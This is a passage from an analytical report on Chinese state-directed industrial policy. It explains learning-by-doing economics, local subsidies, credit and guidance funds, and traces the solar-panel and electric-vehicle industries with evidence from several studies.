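# State-directed investment in strategic industries: China's solar and electric-vehicle record and what it implies for robotics and AI

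## Why a state would accept years of losses, and how China's does it

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has. Governments use subsidies, cheap credit, land, public purchasing and rules on who may sell what. Most major economies practise it in some form, but China probably spends more on it than any other, relative to the size of its economy, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the American research organisation RAND (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026).

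China's central and local governments put money into solar panels, electric cars and batteries for years before those industries became profitable, and Chinese firms now lead the world in all three. The same governments have since turned to humanoid robots, the software that controls them, and AI models. How far the earlier record applies to these newer industries depends on why a state might sensibly fund an industry that loses money, and on how Chinese public money reaches firms.

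In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used AI language models to sort about three million Chinese government documents from 2000 to 2022. They count a measure as industrial policy only if a government takes specific action, favours a particular industry or activity, and aims to shape the long-run structure of the economy. This definition excludes pandemic relief and China's entry into the World Trade Organization, though exporters gained a great deal from entry. It includes measures that regulate or hold back an industry, which make up about 30% of the industrial policy documents they found.

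### Learning by doing

The usual economic case for accepting losses is the infant-industry argument. A country's new producers may eventually match established foreign ones, even if they can't today, provided they get to produce in the meantime. Alexander Hamilton made this argument for American manufacturing in 1791, and Friedrich List made it for German manufacturing fifty years later.

The modern version leans on learning by doing, the fall in a maker's unit cost that comes from its accumulated production experience. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers tune the machines, and managers find out which steps they can drop. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the pattern in aircraft factories in 1936, and economists have since measured it in ships, chips and car batteries. The standard formula is

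C(Q) = C1 · Q^(−b)

where C1 is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far, C(Q) is the cost of the latest one, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate, meaning the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). A value of b of about 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

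Suppose an entrant with that learning rate makes its first unit for 100, while an established foreign firm sells the same product for 50.

| Units made so far | Cost of the latest unit | Profit or loss at a price of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −50 |
| 2 | 80 | −30 |
| 4 | 64 | −14 |
| 8 | 51 | −1 |
| 16 | 41 | +9 |

After three doublings, the entrant is still losing money. Its ninth unit is the first to cost less than 50. By then it has lost about 135 in total, which it does not earn back until the 24th unit.

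Interest makes the early losses harder to recover, especially when production is slow. If the entrant makes one unit a month (a "unit" can be a batch of ten thousand) and pays 10% a year on its losses, it breaks even overall in the 25th month. If it makes one unit a year with the same technology, learning rate and interest rate, it never breaks even, because the later profits, discounted to the start, come to less than half of the early losses. This is a large part of why governments that believe in learning by doing push for high volume early.

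The example favors the entrant by assuming the price stays at 50. Established firms learn too, so the price would fall. Learning rates are also hard to estimate from real data, because costs fall for other reasons while production grows, such as cheaper materials, bigger plants or research done elsewhere. So even if costs have historically fallen 20% with each doubling of production, a subsidy that doubles production would not necessarily lower them by 20%.

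### When the losses are worth paying

Textbooks still use two nineteenth-century tests of whether temporary protection is justified. John Stuart Mill required that the industry later survive without it. Charles Bastable added that the later gains must repay the losses along the way. The entrant above passes Mill's test at either speed, because a firm with costs of 41 can survive at a price of 50, but it passes Bastable's test only at the faster speed.

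Passing both tests does not show that a government should pay. If later profits cover the early losses, a private investor ought to be willing to fund the firm, so the argument for state funding needs a reason why private investors would stop too early.

One reason for a state to accept losses is that knowledge spreads between firms. Engineers change employers and rivals take products apart, so the pioneer bears the whole cost of learning while its competitors share the benefit. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its economic model of Chinese solar manufacturing, in which one firm's past innovation spreads to firms in other cities. This spread of knowledge justifies help with learning, but not every kind of help. The American economist Robert Baldwin pointed out in 1969 that a tariff does not solve the problem, because protected latecomers can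 still copy the protected pioneer.

The other standard reason is that most funds will not wait as long as many advanced-technology firms need, which DiPippo and colleagues put at 12 to 15 years.

Governments may also want things that don't appear in a firm's accounts. Under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, independence from foreign suppliers has become an aim in itself. DiPippo and colleagues tracked how often phrases for 13 policy goals appeared in Chinese academic journals between 2015 and 2025. Self-reliance rose the most, and employment and wages came last. A state with that priority may knowingly keep an industry that fails Bastable's test in money terms. But a government can cite "security" to excuse almost any loss, and nobody outside it can check whether the benefit justifies the loss.

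Critics of industrial policy have long objected that officials choose the wrong industries, support never ends, and public money keeps alive firms that should close. Fang and colleagues note that most early empirical studies found such policies useless or harmful. Later studies of episodes such as South Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s use better methods to separate cause from coincidence, and their findings are much more favourable.

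The evidence suggests that Chinese cities choose industries better than a sceptic might expect. Fang and colleagues find that cities tend to favour industries in which they already have an advantage, and that richer cities with abler administrations do this more reliably. But in cities that copy a pioneer's choice, firms in the copied industry have lower revenues, profits and productivity on average, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a Stanford University centre's summary of the same research.

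The record on ending support is worse. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce in May 2026, describes Chinese support as "persistent, not temporary". Its example is CRRC, the state-owned train maker. High-speed rail has become a lower national priority because Chinese firms have mastered it, yet CRRC still receives more in direct subsidies than all but six other listed Chinese companies. The Chamber represents American businesses, some of which compete with Chinese firms, and the report's tone reflects that, but the CRRC figure is hard to dismiss. An industry that never has to operate without support has not passed Mill's test, even if it exports successfully.

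The steel industry is an example of how weak firms survive. Provinces or cities own many Chinese steelmakers. *Beyond overcapacity*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that local governments commonly steer construction contracts to their own mills and that some bar steel from neighboring provinces. This protection lets the mills survive on little or no profit, so the mergers and closures that would cut capacity do not happen.

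### From a plan in Beijing to a factory in a city

China has written five-year plans since 1953. The early ones followed the Soviet model of central planning, while today's mostly signal priorities. Two central bodies share much of the responsibility for turning the plans into programmes: the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency set up in 2003, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, set up in 2008. After each national plan, ministries write plans for individual sectors, and provinces and cities write their own versions.

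Officials also sort industries by maturity. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, explain that "future industries" are strategic high-tech fields whose markets are still immature. The government reclassifies a field as an "emerging industry" once the science yields products that firms can sell. In 2010 the central government chose seven strategic emerging industries, including new energy and new energy vehicles (China's category for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles).

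Provincial and local governments then do most of the detailed work. Fang and colleagues identified some 770,000 industrial policy documents, and Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite the share from below the central government as 84%, though the exact figure depends on the count. In the May 2025 version of Fang and colleagues' paper, provinces issued 44.8% of the documents and cities 38.5%, for a total of 83%. Including counties and townships raises the total to almost 87%, and the central government issued 13.2%. Because one central decision can move more money than many city notices, these document counts are better evidence of who designs and runs the policies than of who pays for them.

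City and central governments also use different policy tools. SCCEI reports that fiscal subsidies appear in 48% of city documents and 25% of central ones, while infrastructure spending appears in 23% of city documents and 11% of central ones. The central government relies more on regulation and market-access rules.

Local officials have personal reasons to take part. Their superiors judge them partly on growth, investment and tax revenue, and compare them with officials in neighbouring cities. DiPippo and colleagues conclude that economic growth still dominates promotions, even though Xi has added other criteria. A factory also brings its city a share of value-added and corporate income tax for as long as it runs. So when Beijing names an industry as a priority, many mayors want a plant of their own and bid for one with whatever resources they control.

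Land is the clearest case. International Monetary Fund economists, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, examined about 1.6 million land sales between 2010 and 2023. They found that manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less than other buyers did for plots within a kilometre sold at around the same time. Some of that gap would exist without any policy, because land for flats and shops is worth more than land for a factory, and China's housing boom widened the difference. But the pattern also fits local governments' incentives, since they raised cash by selling residential land at high prices and could attract taxpaying businesses by selling industrial land cheaply.

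Cheap credit comes mainly from state-owned banks. The OECD estimates that below-market borrowing was worth more than 2% of revenue to the Chinese firms in its sample in 2023, more than in any other region it covered. The central bank also lends to banks at low rates on condition that they lend on to favoured sectors. Rhodium Group reports that the quota for science and technology loans of this kind rose from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion by early 2026. DiPippo and colleagues doubt that much of this credit reaches new ideas. Many commercially minded firms pay for investment out of their own profits, while heavy industry and state-linked firms with weaker finances depend more on loans. In their view, bank credit works best for adding capacity and replacing equipment, and poorly for long and uncertain research. Added capacity allows the higher output that moves an industry along its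 learning curve, but it can also lead to overcapacity, where factories can make far more than buyers will take at prices that cover costs.

Tax relief is also part of the usual package. Using tax records, Fang and colleagues compared firms before and after a supportive policy targeted their industry. According to SCCEI's summary, firms received 6% more in subsidies after being targeted, their tax deduction rates were 5.3 percentage points higher, and they were 2.3 percentage points more likely to get a long-term loan. New firms also entered the targeted industries. Productivity rose where governments used research support, equity investment or industrial clusters, but fell where they used tools that encouraged any firm to enter, probably because those tools drew in weaker firms. As an industry matures, local governments shift from entry subsidies and cheap land towards research, training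 and supply chains. Cities that copied others were slower to use the more advanced tools.

The rivalry between cities therefore produces many entrants and attempts, but many of the attempts duplicate one another. In 2025, Xi complained about this duplication, asking whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

Beijing began tightening its control earlier than that, in 2013 according to Fang and colleagues, and cities then followed their superiors' choice of industries more closely. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) studied millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and concluded that this tightening reduced local adaptation, often at a real economic cost. If they are right, local governments have less freedom to experiment in backing robots and AI than they had when they first backed solar panels.

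### Guidance funds

Chinese governments have also become investors through government guidance funds, which buy stakes in firms in favoured industries, often alongside private investors. The government puts in the first money and sets the priorities, and professional managers pick the firms. The advantage over a grant is that if a firm succeeds, the public owns part of it and can reinvest the proceeds.

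DiPippo and colleagues trace the growth of guidance funds from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024. By 2025 the funds had been promised more than 13 trillion yuan (roughly $1.8 trillion) and had invested about half of it. Headline totals are therefore a poor measure of money spent. One study they cite found that by 2021 only 26% of 1,849 funds had reached their target size, and only about a third had made even one investment.

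Many of these funds lacked the patience that was supposed to set them apart from private investors. They typically ran for six or seven years, about half as long as a firm with difficult technology needs. More than half of the local funds had contracts that required a start-up to buy back its shares if it missed a revenue target or failed to list on a stock exchange, which made the investment more like a loan. Fund managers faced audits and blame for losses, so they favoured large or well-connected firms. Local funds also had to invest within their own territory, and in poorer provinces that often meant backing weak firms because there were no strong ones. Corruption added to the waste.

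The central government began rewriting its rules for investment funds in January 2025. Under its guidelines, supervisors should not judge a fund on one project or one year, and they may excuse managers who lose money after doing proper checks. Trial regulations of January 2026 added national lists of what funds may and may not buy, with annual reviews. Shanghai has set up a 10-billion-yuan fund with a 15-year life. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to say whether these changes have improved the choice of investments.

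Rhodium Group calculates that government-led investors, including state-owned enterprises, supplied 81% of the outside capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019. It attributes the increase partly to public money crowding out private money. But private investors had other reasons to retreat, including Beijing's crackdown on internet companies in the early 2020s, and the figures don't measure how much each factor contributed.

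### Made in China 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In 2015, China's central government issued Made in China 2025, a plan to make ten manufacturing sectors world-class within a decade. The sectors included robotics, new energy vehicles, aircraft and information technology. A companion volume, known as the Green Book, set market-share targets for domestic producers, and these targets were largely what alarmed foreign governments and companies. Rhodium Group judges that China came close to its aims in several sectors, including new energy vehicles, but fell short in advanced chips, aerospace and biomedicine.

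The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030, with industry near the centre. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies where China still depends on other countries, such as chips, industrial machine tools and basic software. It also lists ten new fields for priority support, including embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. The plan still includes industries that China already dominates, but in more advanced forms, such as "new solar cells" and "new types of batteries".

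Money is tighter than it was in 2015. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as a property slump reduced cities' income from land. Beijing has responded by relying more on banks, funds and state-owned firms, which spreads the cost and makes it harder to see. The new plan also makes a "unified national market" a core objective, with common rules meant to stop provinces from outbidding one another and shutting out each other's goods. But the local planning offices that would have to carry this out still answer mainly to local governments.

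## Solar panels: from city subsidies to most of world production

When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its factories made less than 1% of the world's solar panels. In 2024 they made about 80%. City governments started this expansion with little direction from Beijing. The firms they backed used Australian research and German, Italian and American machines. These firms sold most of their panels to Europeans whose governments subsidised solar power.

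Making a panel takes four main steps. Refineries purify silicon, which comes from quartz, into polysilicon. Other plants cast the polysilicon into ingots and slice them into thin wafers. Cell makers etch the wafers and print silver contacts on them, so that each one turns light into electricity. Module makers then connect the cells and seal them under glass in an aluminium frame to make a finished panel, which the industry calls a module.

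China leads at every step of solar panel production. *Recent trends*, a 2026 review by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts China's share of world supply in 2024 at 90% for polysilicon and wafers and 80% for modules. Its share of cell production had passed 80% by 2021, according to slides that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues presented in July 2026. The IEA expects China's share to fall slightly by 2030, to more than 80% for polysilicon and wafers and over 70% for modules, as India and the United States expand their own production.

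### Factories for European customers, 2000–2009

Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, was among the first to back a solar firm. Its officials wanted high-tech industry and persuaded Shi Zhengrong, who had taken up solar research in Australia, to come home. They put up $6 million to start his company, Suntech, in 2001 (Shine, *Creditors force Suntech into bankruptcy court*), and the city took a 75% stake in return (Nahm, 2023, *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?*). Shi later bought out the state investors with help from a group led by the American bank Goldman Sachs, and Suntech listed its shares in New York in 2005.

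Other cities also backed solar manufacturers. Xinyu supported LDK, a wafer maker that Peng Xiaofeng founded in 2006 after making a fortune from gloves and other protective gear. Trina, Yingli, Canadian Solar and JA Solar set up elsewhere, often in special zones where local governments offered cheap land and lower taxes.

Nahm argues that all this happened almost entirely without central guidance. Beijing's research programmes did help draw scientists home, its plan for 2001–2005 listed solar as a target, and a 2005 law gave cities a legal basis for subsidising renewable energy. But Banares-Sanchez and colleagues describe the early national policy as mostly exhortation, and the central government did not subsidise panel installation nationwide until 2009.

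The science came mainly from the University of New South Wales in Sydney, where many of the industry's Chinese researchers had trained. They brought their knowledge home, so solar firms had less need for the licences and joint development deals common in other Chinese high-tech industries. Firms also gained know-how from the equipment they bought. In 2000 the German firm Centrotherm began selling Chinese customers complete production lines, which let them make cells without having developed the process themselves. Chinese laboratories still trailed foreign ones, but by 2007 Chinese factories were mass-producing panels at least as efficient as their competitors'.

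Almost all of those panels went abroad. In 2007 Chinese firms made 1,340 megawatts of panels, while buyers in China installed 20. Germany had improved its solar subsidies in 2004, and Spain also offered generous support. Spain provided half of Trina's revenue in 2007 and 64% of Yingli's. European subsidies therefore paid for much of the early production from which Chinese firms learned.

### Lost customers and easy credit, 2009–2014

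After the 2008 financial crisis, Spain cut its solar subsidies to reduce its budget deficit. Spain's share of Yingli's revenue fell to 6% in 2009. Germany bought more for a while, but the industry had built more factories than its remaining customers needed.

Beijing responded by subsidising solar power at home. The Golden Sun programme, launched in 2009, paid up to half the investment cost of grid-connected solar projects and up to 70% for off-grid ones. In 2011, a national feed-in tariff guaranteed solar plants an above-market price for their electricity. The home market grew slowly at first. Installations in China equalled 4% of Chinese panel output in 2010 and 15% in 2012.

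China included solar among its strategic emerging industries in 2010, which also encouraged local governments and state-owned banks to keep financing factories. According to press reports, state banks offered wind and solar firms $47 billion in credit lines between 2010 and 2012, though the firms had drawn only a fraction of that by the end of 2011. Another estimate puts loans for new factories up to 2012 at $18 billion.

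Nahm finds little public evidence that these loans carried interest rates far below the market. Solar firms benefited more from the banks' leniency when the firms got into trouble. In 2011 Trina broke the profit conditions attached to a loan, and its banks waived those conditions for the rest of the loan. The state-owned China Development Bank gave it a new $180 million credit facility the same year. When Trina broke more conditions in 2012, it got another waiver, and the bank rewrote the terms.

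So manufacturers kept adding factories. Trina's annual module capacity rose from 600 megawatts in 2009 to 2,400 in 2012, but it made only 1,720 megawatts of modules that year. Across the industry, plants ran at just over 60% of capacity in 2009 and just under 50% in 2011. Local officials still had reason to support expansion because they were judged on growth. Jiangsu, the province that includes Wuxi, planned rapid growth in solar manufacturing for 2011–2015 but only a modest increase in renewable electricity.

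Suntech ran out of money in March 2013 and missed a $541 million payment to bondholders (Mcdonald, *Suntech announces default, search for financing (Update)*, 2013). Within days, eight Chinese banks that had lent 7.1 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) to its main Chinese subsidiary took the subsidiary to a bankruptcy court in Wuxi. *Suntech Power*, a legal note by Wang and Chen, explains that the foreign bondholders had no say in the Chinese proceedings because they had lent to the offshore parent company. Suntech's board appointed a new president from a company owned by the Wuxi government, where he had been an executive, and the city worked to save the jobs.

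Suntech had problems besides too many factories and too few customers. In 2012 it revealed that it held $690 million in apparently fraudulent German bonds, according to Physics Today's *Chinese solar industry continues to suffer* (2013).

LDK also went bankrupt in the shake-out after 2012. Neither failure stopped China's expansion, since other cities had backed rival firms. This duplication worsened overcapacity, but it also kept the industry from depending on any one company.

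China was meanwhile moving into polysilicon, which American, German and Japanese firms had dominated. Between 2010 and 2015 its new plants pushed the price down by more than 70%. Many of these plants are in Xinjiang, in the far west, where electricity is cheap. The US government has also named silicon from the region as a product of state-directed forced labour. Nahm writes that China came to lead most of the supply chain without structural advantages in input costs, but that is hard to reconcile with its polysilicon production. The IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* attributes 65% of the production cost gap in wafers and polysilicon to energy and labour.

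### Smaller subsidies and better cells, 2015–2022

By the mid-2010s, the home market had become expensive to support. A surcharge on electricity bills paid for the feed-in tariff, but it raised too little, and the owners of solar plants often waited a long time for their money. The planning agency announced in 2015 that it would start cutting the rates. In the provinces with the lowest rate, the guaranteed price fell from 0.90 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2015 to 0.50 after June 2018. Panels were getting cheaper too, so developers kept building, and China reached its 2020 installation target three years early. The government then moved to auctions, in which developers compete by asking for lower payments.

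The Top Runner programme, announced in 2015, reserved part of each year's new solar capacity for panels that met a minimum efficiency, initially 17% for the more efficient of the two main cell types. The developer that could meet the standard at the lowest price won the right to build. The programme gave manufacturers a reason to improve their cells, whereas the ordinary feed-in tariff paid the same for electricity from any panel. High-efficiency installations in western China eventually matched the cost of ordinary grid power.

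By then, Chinese firms had become innovators themselves. According to Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, Chinese teams set none of the world records for solar cell efficiency before 2005 and now set almost half. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, counts nine Chinese records in 2025.

Foreign tariffs pushed some final assembly to other Asian countries during these years, but the plants there kept buying Chinese wafers. China's central government never removed the incentives that led cities to build too much capacity. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm 2023) calls the industry "a study in addressing unintended consequences without fixing their underlying causes". That is a fair description of how Beijing managed overcapacity, but it is less fair to Top Runner, which used competition to pursue a clear aim.

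### Measuring what city subsidies caused

The history doesn't show how much the subsidies mattered. European demand, returning scientists and imported machines also helped the subsidized firms, some of which might have grown without help from a city. *Ray of Hope?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to separate these causes.

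The researchers read about 2,000 solar policy documents and kept those that offered money and stated how much. They found 78 subsidy policies in 43 of China's 358 cities, the first in 2007. Of these, 61 supported installation, 27 production and 12 innovation, with some supporting more than one. In 2018, for example, Hefei offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new production line, and in 2011 Guilin promised firms 10,000 yuan if their research centre won provincial certification. The team then traced 1,718 panel makers through patent, company and customs records from 2004 to 2020, though some of the data end earlier.

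A city with a promising solar firm may be more likely to offer a subsidy, which would bias a simple comparison of cities with and without subsidies. The study reduces this bias with a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For the cities that began subsidising in a given year, the method builds a comparison group from cities that never did, weighted so that the group's average followed the same trend as the subsidising cities before the policy began. The estimated effect is the later change in the subsidising cities minus the later change in the weighted average.

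Suppose a subsidising city's solar firms go from 10 patents a year to 25, while those in its comparison mix go from 8 to 14. The subsidy's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 15 minus 6, or 9 patents a year. This assumes that the two groups were moving in parallel before the subsidy, though they need not have started at the same level. The estimate would still be wrong if something else, such as a new railway or an unusually able mayor, had arrived along with the subsidy. For the earliest subsidies, from 2007, the trend can be checked over only three prior years.

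On average, subsidies raised patenting by solar firms by 64%, equivalent to a rise from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in a typical city. They also raised the number of solar firms by 21% and increased revenue, production capacity and exports. The effect on patents lasted at least 13 years. Chinese patents can be cheap to obtain and worth little, but the increase was similar when the researchers weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. The increase did not appear in design patents, the least demanding kind.

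The 64% figure depends on how one measures the change. It comes from a nearly logarithmic scale, on which going from 2 patents to 4 counts about as much as going from 50 to 100. The paper's appendix repeats the analysis in ordinary units, and the results are less uniform. The table gives the estimated yearly effect on a subsidising city. An asterisk marks results statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

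| Outcome | Average city | Any subsidy | Installation subsidy | Production subsidy | Production and innovation subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 13.1 | +6.3 | −7.1 | +20.0* | +25.6 |
| Solar firms | 2.9 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +2.9 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 157 | +135 | −1 | +329* | +397* |
| Exports ($ million) | 19 | +22 | +5 | +27* | +32 |

Measured in ordinary units, the effect of all subsidies combined on patents could be zero. The effect of production subsidies is more certain because it is clear on either scale.

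### Why paying factories did more than paying customers

A city that subsidises solar installation cannot easily keep the benefit for local manufacturers. When Beijing's city government began paying for solar power in 2010, a developer there could buy panels from Wuxi or anywhere else. Hefei's subsidy for production lines went only to factories in Hefei. Production subsidies also encouraged innovation indirectly. A better process costs about the same to develop whether a firm makes a thousand panels or a million, so it is worth more to a firm with high output. The researchers trained a program to recognise patents for process improvements and found that these also rose, which fits learning by doing.

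But comparing cities understates the effect of installation subsidies, because factories elsewhere in China also benefit from them. It also cannot detect the effect of German or Spanish subsidies, or of China's national feed-in tariff, because these reached every Chinese city at about the same time. The early industry depended on such subsidies. The study therefore shows that a city wanting solar factories should subsidise the manufacturers, but not that an industry can do without subsidised customers.

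Installation subsidies also reduced local air pollution, lowering fine particles by about 3% of the average level. No other type of subsidy measurably reduced it.

Solar patents and revenue also rose in cities that offered no production subsidy but bordered one that did, so the knowledge that spread across city boundaries seems to have outweighed any business lost to the subsidised city. The 64% estimate is therefore probably too low, because some of the comparison cities were benefiting too. When the researchers removed these neighbours from the comparison, the estimated effect on patents rose to roughly 100%.

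### From individual cities to the whole industry

Adding up the city results would not give the national effect, because firms compete nationwide and learn from one another. The researchers therefore built an economic model of China's cities. In the model, solar firms decide whether to enter, how much to make and whether to pay for innovation, which lowers their own costs immediately and other firms' costs later. The researchers set subsidy levels so that the model would reproduce the effects they had measured in the cities. The resulting subsidies were 16% of production costs for production, 12% of innovation costs for innovation, and 8% for installation. They then reran the model without city subsidies.

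Without city subsidies, solar revenue would still have grown by about 270% between 2006 and 2020, because demand for electricity was rising in China and abroad. The subsidies added another 230 percentage points. The paper divides 230 by 600 to get their share of revenue growth, 38%, but the two parts add up to 500, which would make the share 46%. The paper's broader estimate, that subsidies explain 40–50% of the changes in innovation, revenue and prices, is safer than any single figure.

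In the paper's model, solar prices fall by 25% without city subsidies and by 50% with them, so the subsidies account for half of the fall in the model. Actual panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, so the model reproduces only part of the decline.

The paper also estimates that each $1 of subsidy brought China $1.65 of social benefit, or $3.24 including avoided climate damage. The $1.65 is the increase in solar manufacturers' revenue minus the coal industry's lost revenue. The paper does not subtract the cost of making the panels, on the grounds that this money went to Chinese workers and suppliers. That would be right if those workers and materials would otherwise have been idle, but many would have been used to make something else.

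The $1.65 is a reasonable estimate of the revenue each dollar of subsidy generated, but it overstates what producers gained, possibly by a lot. Solar firms in the model charge 25% more than their unit cost, so they keep about a fifth of their revenue after paying that cost. If everything they bought with the rest had been equally useful elsewhere, a dollar of subsidy would have brought producers about 33 cents, before their fixed costs. Consumers gained separately from cheaper electricity, by an estimated equivalent of a 1.4% rise in overall consumer welfare.

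The paper mainly recommends spending more on innovation. In its model, the same total budget would have returned $5.24 per dollar if every city had paid about 75% of the cost of innovating, with small subsidies for production and installation. The extra return comes from knowledge spreading between firms.

No city tried a plan like this, and a 75% subsidy is far outside anything in the data. Only ten cities subsidised innovation, and all of them also subsidised production. The researchers could measure the combined effect, but they needed the model to estimate how much came from the innovation subsidies. Cities with both subsidies gained more patents than cities with production subsidies in general, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The advantage of the innovation-heavy plan also depends heavily on how quickly knowledge spreads. Halving that effect in the model reduces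 the plan's gain to electricity consumers from 52% to 27%, which is still more than the 13% from the actual policy on the same assumption. China's solar cities did not test the case for research subsidies, though it is plausible and matches the standard economic argument.

In the model, spreading the same money evenly over all 358 cities would have produced almost the same benefits as the subsidies that cities actually chose. This is a partial answer to critics who say that cities pick badly, since local choice neither wasted nor added much.

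### Costs and support outside the estimate

The study measures the effect of city subsidies, but China's support for solar went well beyond them. National measures such as Golden Sun stay in place when the model removes the city subsidies, so the Chinese state's total contribution was probably larger than 40–50%. The study also checks whether central and provincial policies distort its city results. The main findings held when the analysis covered only cities with the same feed-in tariff, when it stopped in 2013 to exclude Top Runner, and when it left out provinces with their own subsidies.

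Support before 2007 is harder to account for. The model treats 2004–2006 as a period without policy, yet the city of Wuxi had already paid to start Suntech in 2001. The paper's evidence is that the subsidies reported in company accounts jumped in 2007, which suggests that there was little support before then. But those accounts may not record a city's purchase of shares or its guarantee of a bank loan as a subsidy.

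Credit poses the same problem on a larger scale. The study counts cheap loans offered under a published policy, but it would miss a state bank privately excusing a broken loan condition, as Trina's banks did. If such help went mainly to firms in subsidising cities, the study credits the subsidies with growth that bank lending made possible and omits the cost of that lending. The model estimates that all city solar subsidies in 2010 came to about 3 billion yuan, while Suntech's Chinese subsidiary alone owed its banks more than twice that when it failed.

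The study also leaves out the effect on other countries. Chinese subsidies gave the world cheaper panels, but they may have driven out foreign manufacturers that would have made discoveries. The researchers are still working on this question, and they warn that subsidies may work less well in older industries, where there is less left to learn, than they did in solar.

Finally, the data stop in 2020, and the estimate of consumers' gains assumes that nothing changes after that. But after Beijing made its carbon pledge that year, local governments offered solar firms a new round of land, tax breaks and finance, and factory capacity again outgrew demand, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. The IEA reports that the ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024. The $1.65 figure excludes these losses.

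## Electric cars: subsidies to buyers, many entrants and rising quality

European subsidies paid for many of the panels from which Chinese solar firms learned, but China's own governments subsidized its electric cars, mostly by making them cheaper for Chinese buyers. Imports made up only about 5% of the Chinese car market, so most of this money went to cars made in China. Output of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from 18,000 in 2013 to 12.9 million in 2024, according to Li, Pham and colleagues in *The rise of electric vehicles in China*.

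### From city buses to private buyers

The central government first paid for research, spending 880 million yuan between 2001 and 2005 on hybrid, battery and fuel-cell vehicles without choosing between them. In 2009 it started a programme called Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles, which subsidised pilot cities to each put 1,000 new energy vehicles on the road, mainly as buses, taxis and post vans. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* (Lewin, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 25 pilot cities had 27,432 of these vehicles in 2012, but only seven cities had reached 1,000, and private buyers had taken just 4,400 vehicles.

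Public purchasing did more for one firm, BYD, which began as a battery maker in Shenzhen in 1995 and bought a small carmaker in 2003. Shenzhen adopted BYD's electric taxis and buses from 2010, years before many private drivers wanted an electric car.

Rebates for private buyers began in pilot cities in 2010. From 2013 the amount depended on how far a car could drive on one charge. Carmakers took the rebate off the price and the central government reimbursed them. Provinces and cities added their own money, sometimes matching the central rebate in full, and the combined subsidy came to 30–60% of a car's price between 2010 and 2016.

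*The Role of Government in the Market for Electric Vehicles* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) traces how ministries then tightened the requirements for rebates while reducing the amounts. A battery-electric car needed a range of 80 kilometres to qualify in 2013, 150 in 2018 and 250 in 2019. Over the same years, the largest central rebate fell from 60,000 yuan to 25,000. The ministries also told local governments to end their own rebates by late June 2019. Sales fell for six months in a row that year, and in April 2020, during the pandemic, the ministries extended the central rebate to the end of 2022.

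From September 2014 buyers also escaped the 10% purchase tax. Once the rebates ended, this exemption was the main subsidy left to them.

Six large cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, ration number plates for petrol cars by lottery or auction. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (Hao and Li, 2026) puts the price of a Shanghai plate at roughly 90,000 yuan. Electric-car buyers did not have to bid for one, an exemption worth about as much as the early cash rebates. From December 2016 electric cars also began to get green plates, which made it easier to give them parking and traffic privileges. Li and colleagues (2020) estimated that green plates alone raised sales by 18%. A later version of the study put the effect at 37%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower estimate is large for a change in plate colour.

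The dual-credit rule of September 2017 required any firm that made or imported more than 30,000 cars a year to hold credits for new energy vehicles, with a quota of 10% for 2019 and 12% for 2020. Firms could earn credits by making these vehicles or buy credits from firms with a surplus. The rule moved part of the cost of promoting electric cars from the government to firms that still sold mostly petrol cars.

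Many Chinese city households have no charger of their own, so drivers also needed public ones. China had about 30,000 public chargers in 2013 and 2.7 million in 2023. Li and colleagues (2020) studied how chargers and rebates affected sales in 150 cities from 2015 to 2018. They compared neighbouring cities with different policies, and almost identical cars just above and just below the range thresholds for bigger rebates. They concluded that subsidies accounted for over half of the electric cars sold, but that a yuan spent on chargers produced about four times as many extra sales as a yuan spent on rebates. Chargers were scarce in those years, so the advantage has probably shrunk since.

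In 2018 the government let in Tesla, the strongest foreign competitor. Shanghai agreed that Tesla could build a factory without a Chinese partner, which other foreign carmakers had needed, and gave it a reduced tax rate. Production began in late 2019. By 2024 a Chinese-made Tesla Model 3 cost about 35% less than at its launch, so local firms had to match a good car that kept getting cheaper. Infant-industry policy usually shields new firms from such rivals, but Beijing let Tesla in while it was still paying rebates.

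### Hefei's stake in NIO

Cities also bought shares in carmakers. The best-known case is NIO, a start-up founded in 2014 by the internet entrepreneur Li Bin. NIO lost 11.4 billion yuan in 2019 and its share price dropped to $1.19, according to Gasgoo's *After Hefei, Who Is the Next "Master Strategist"?*. A 10-billion-yuan deal with a development zone in Beijing fell through.

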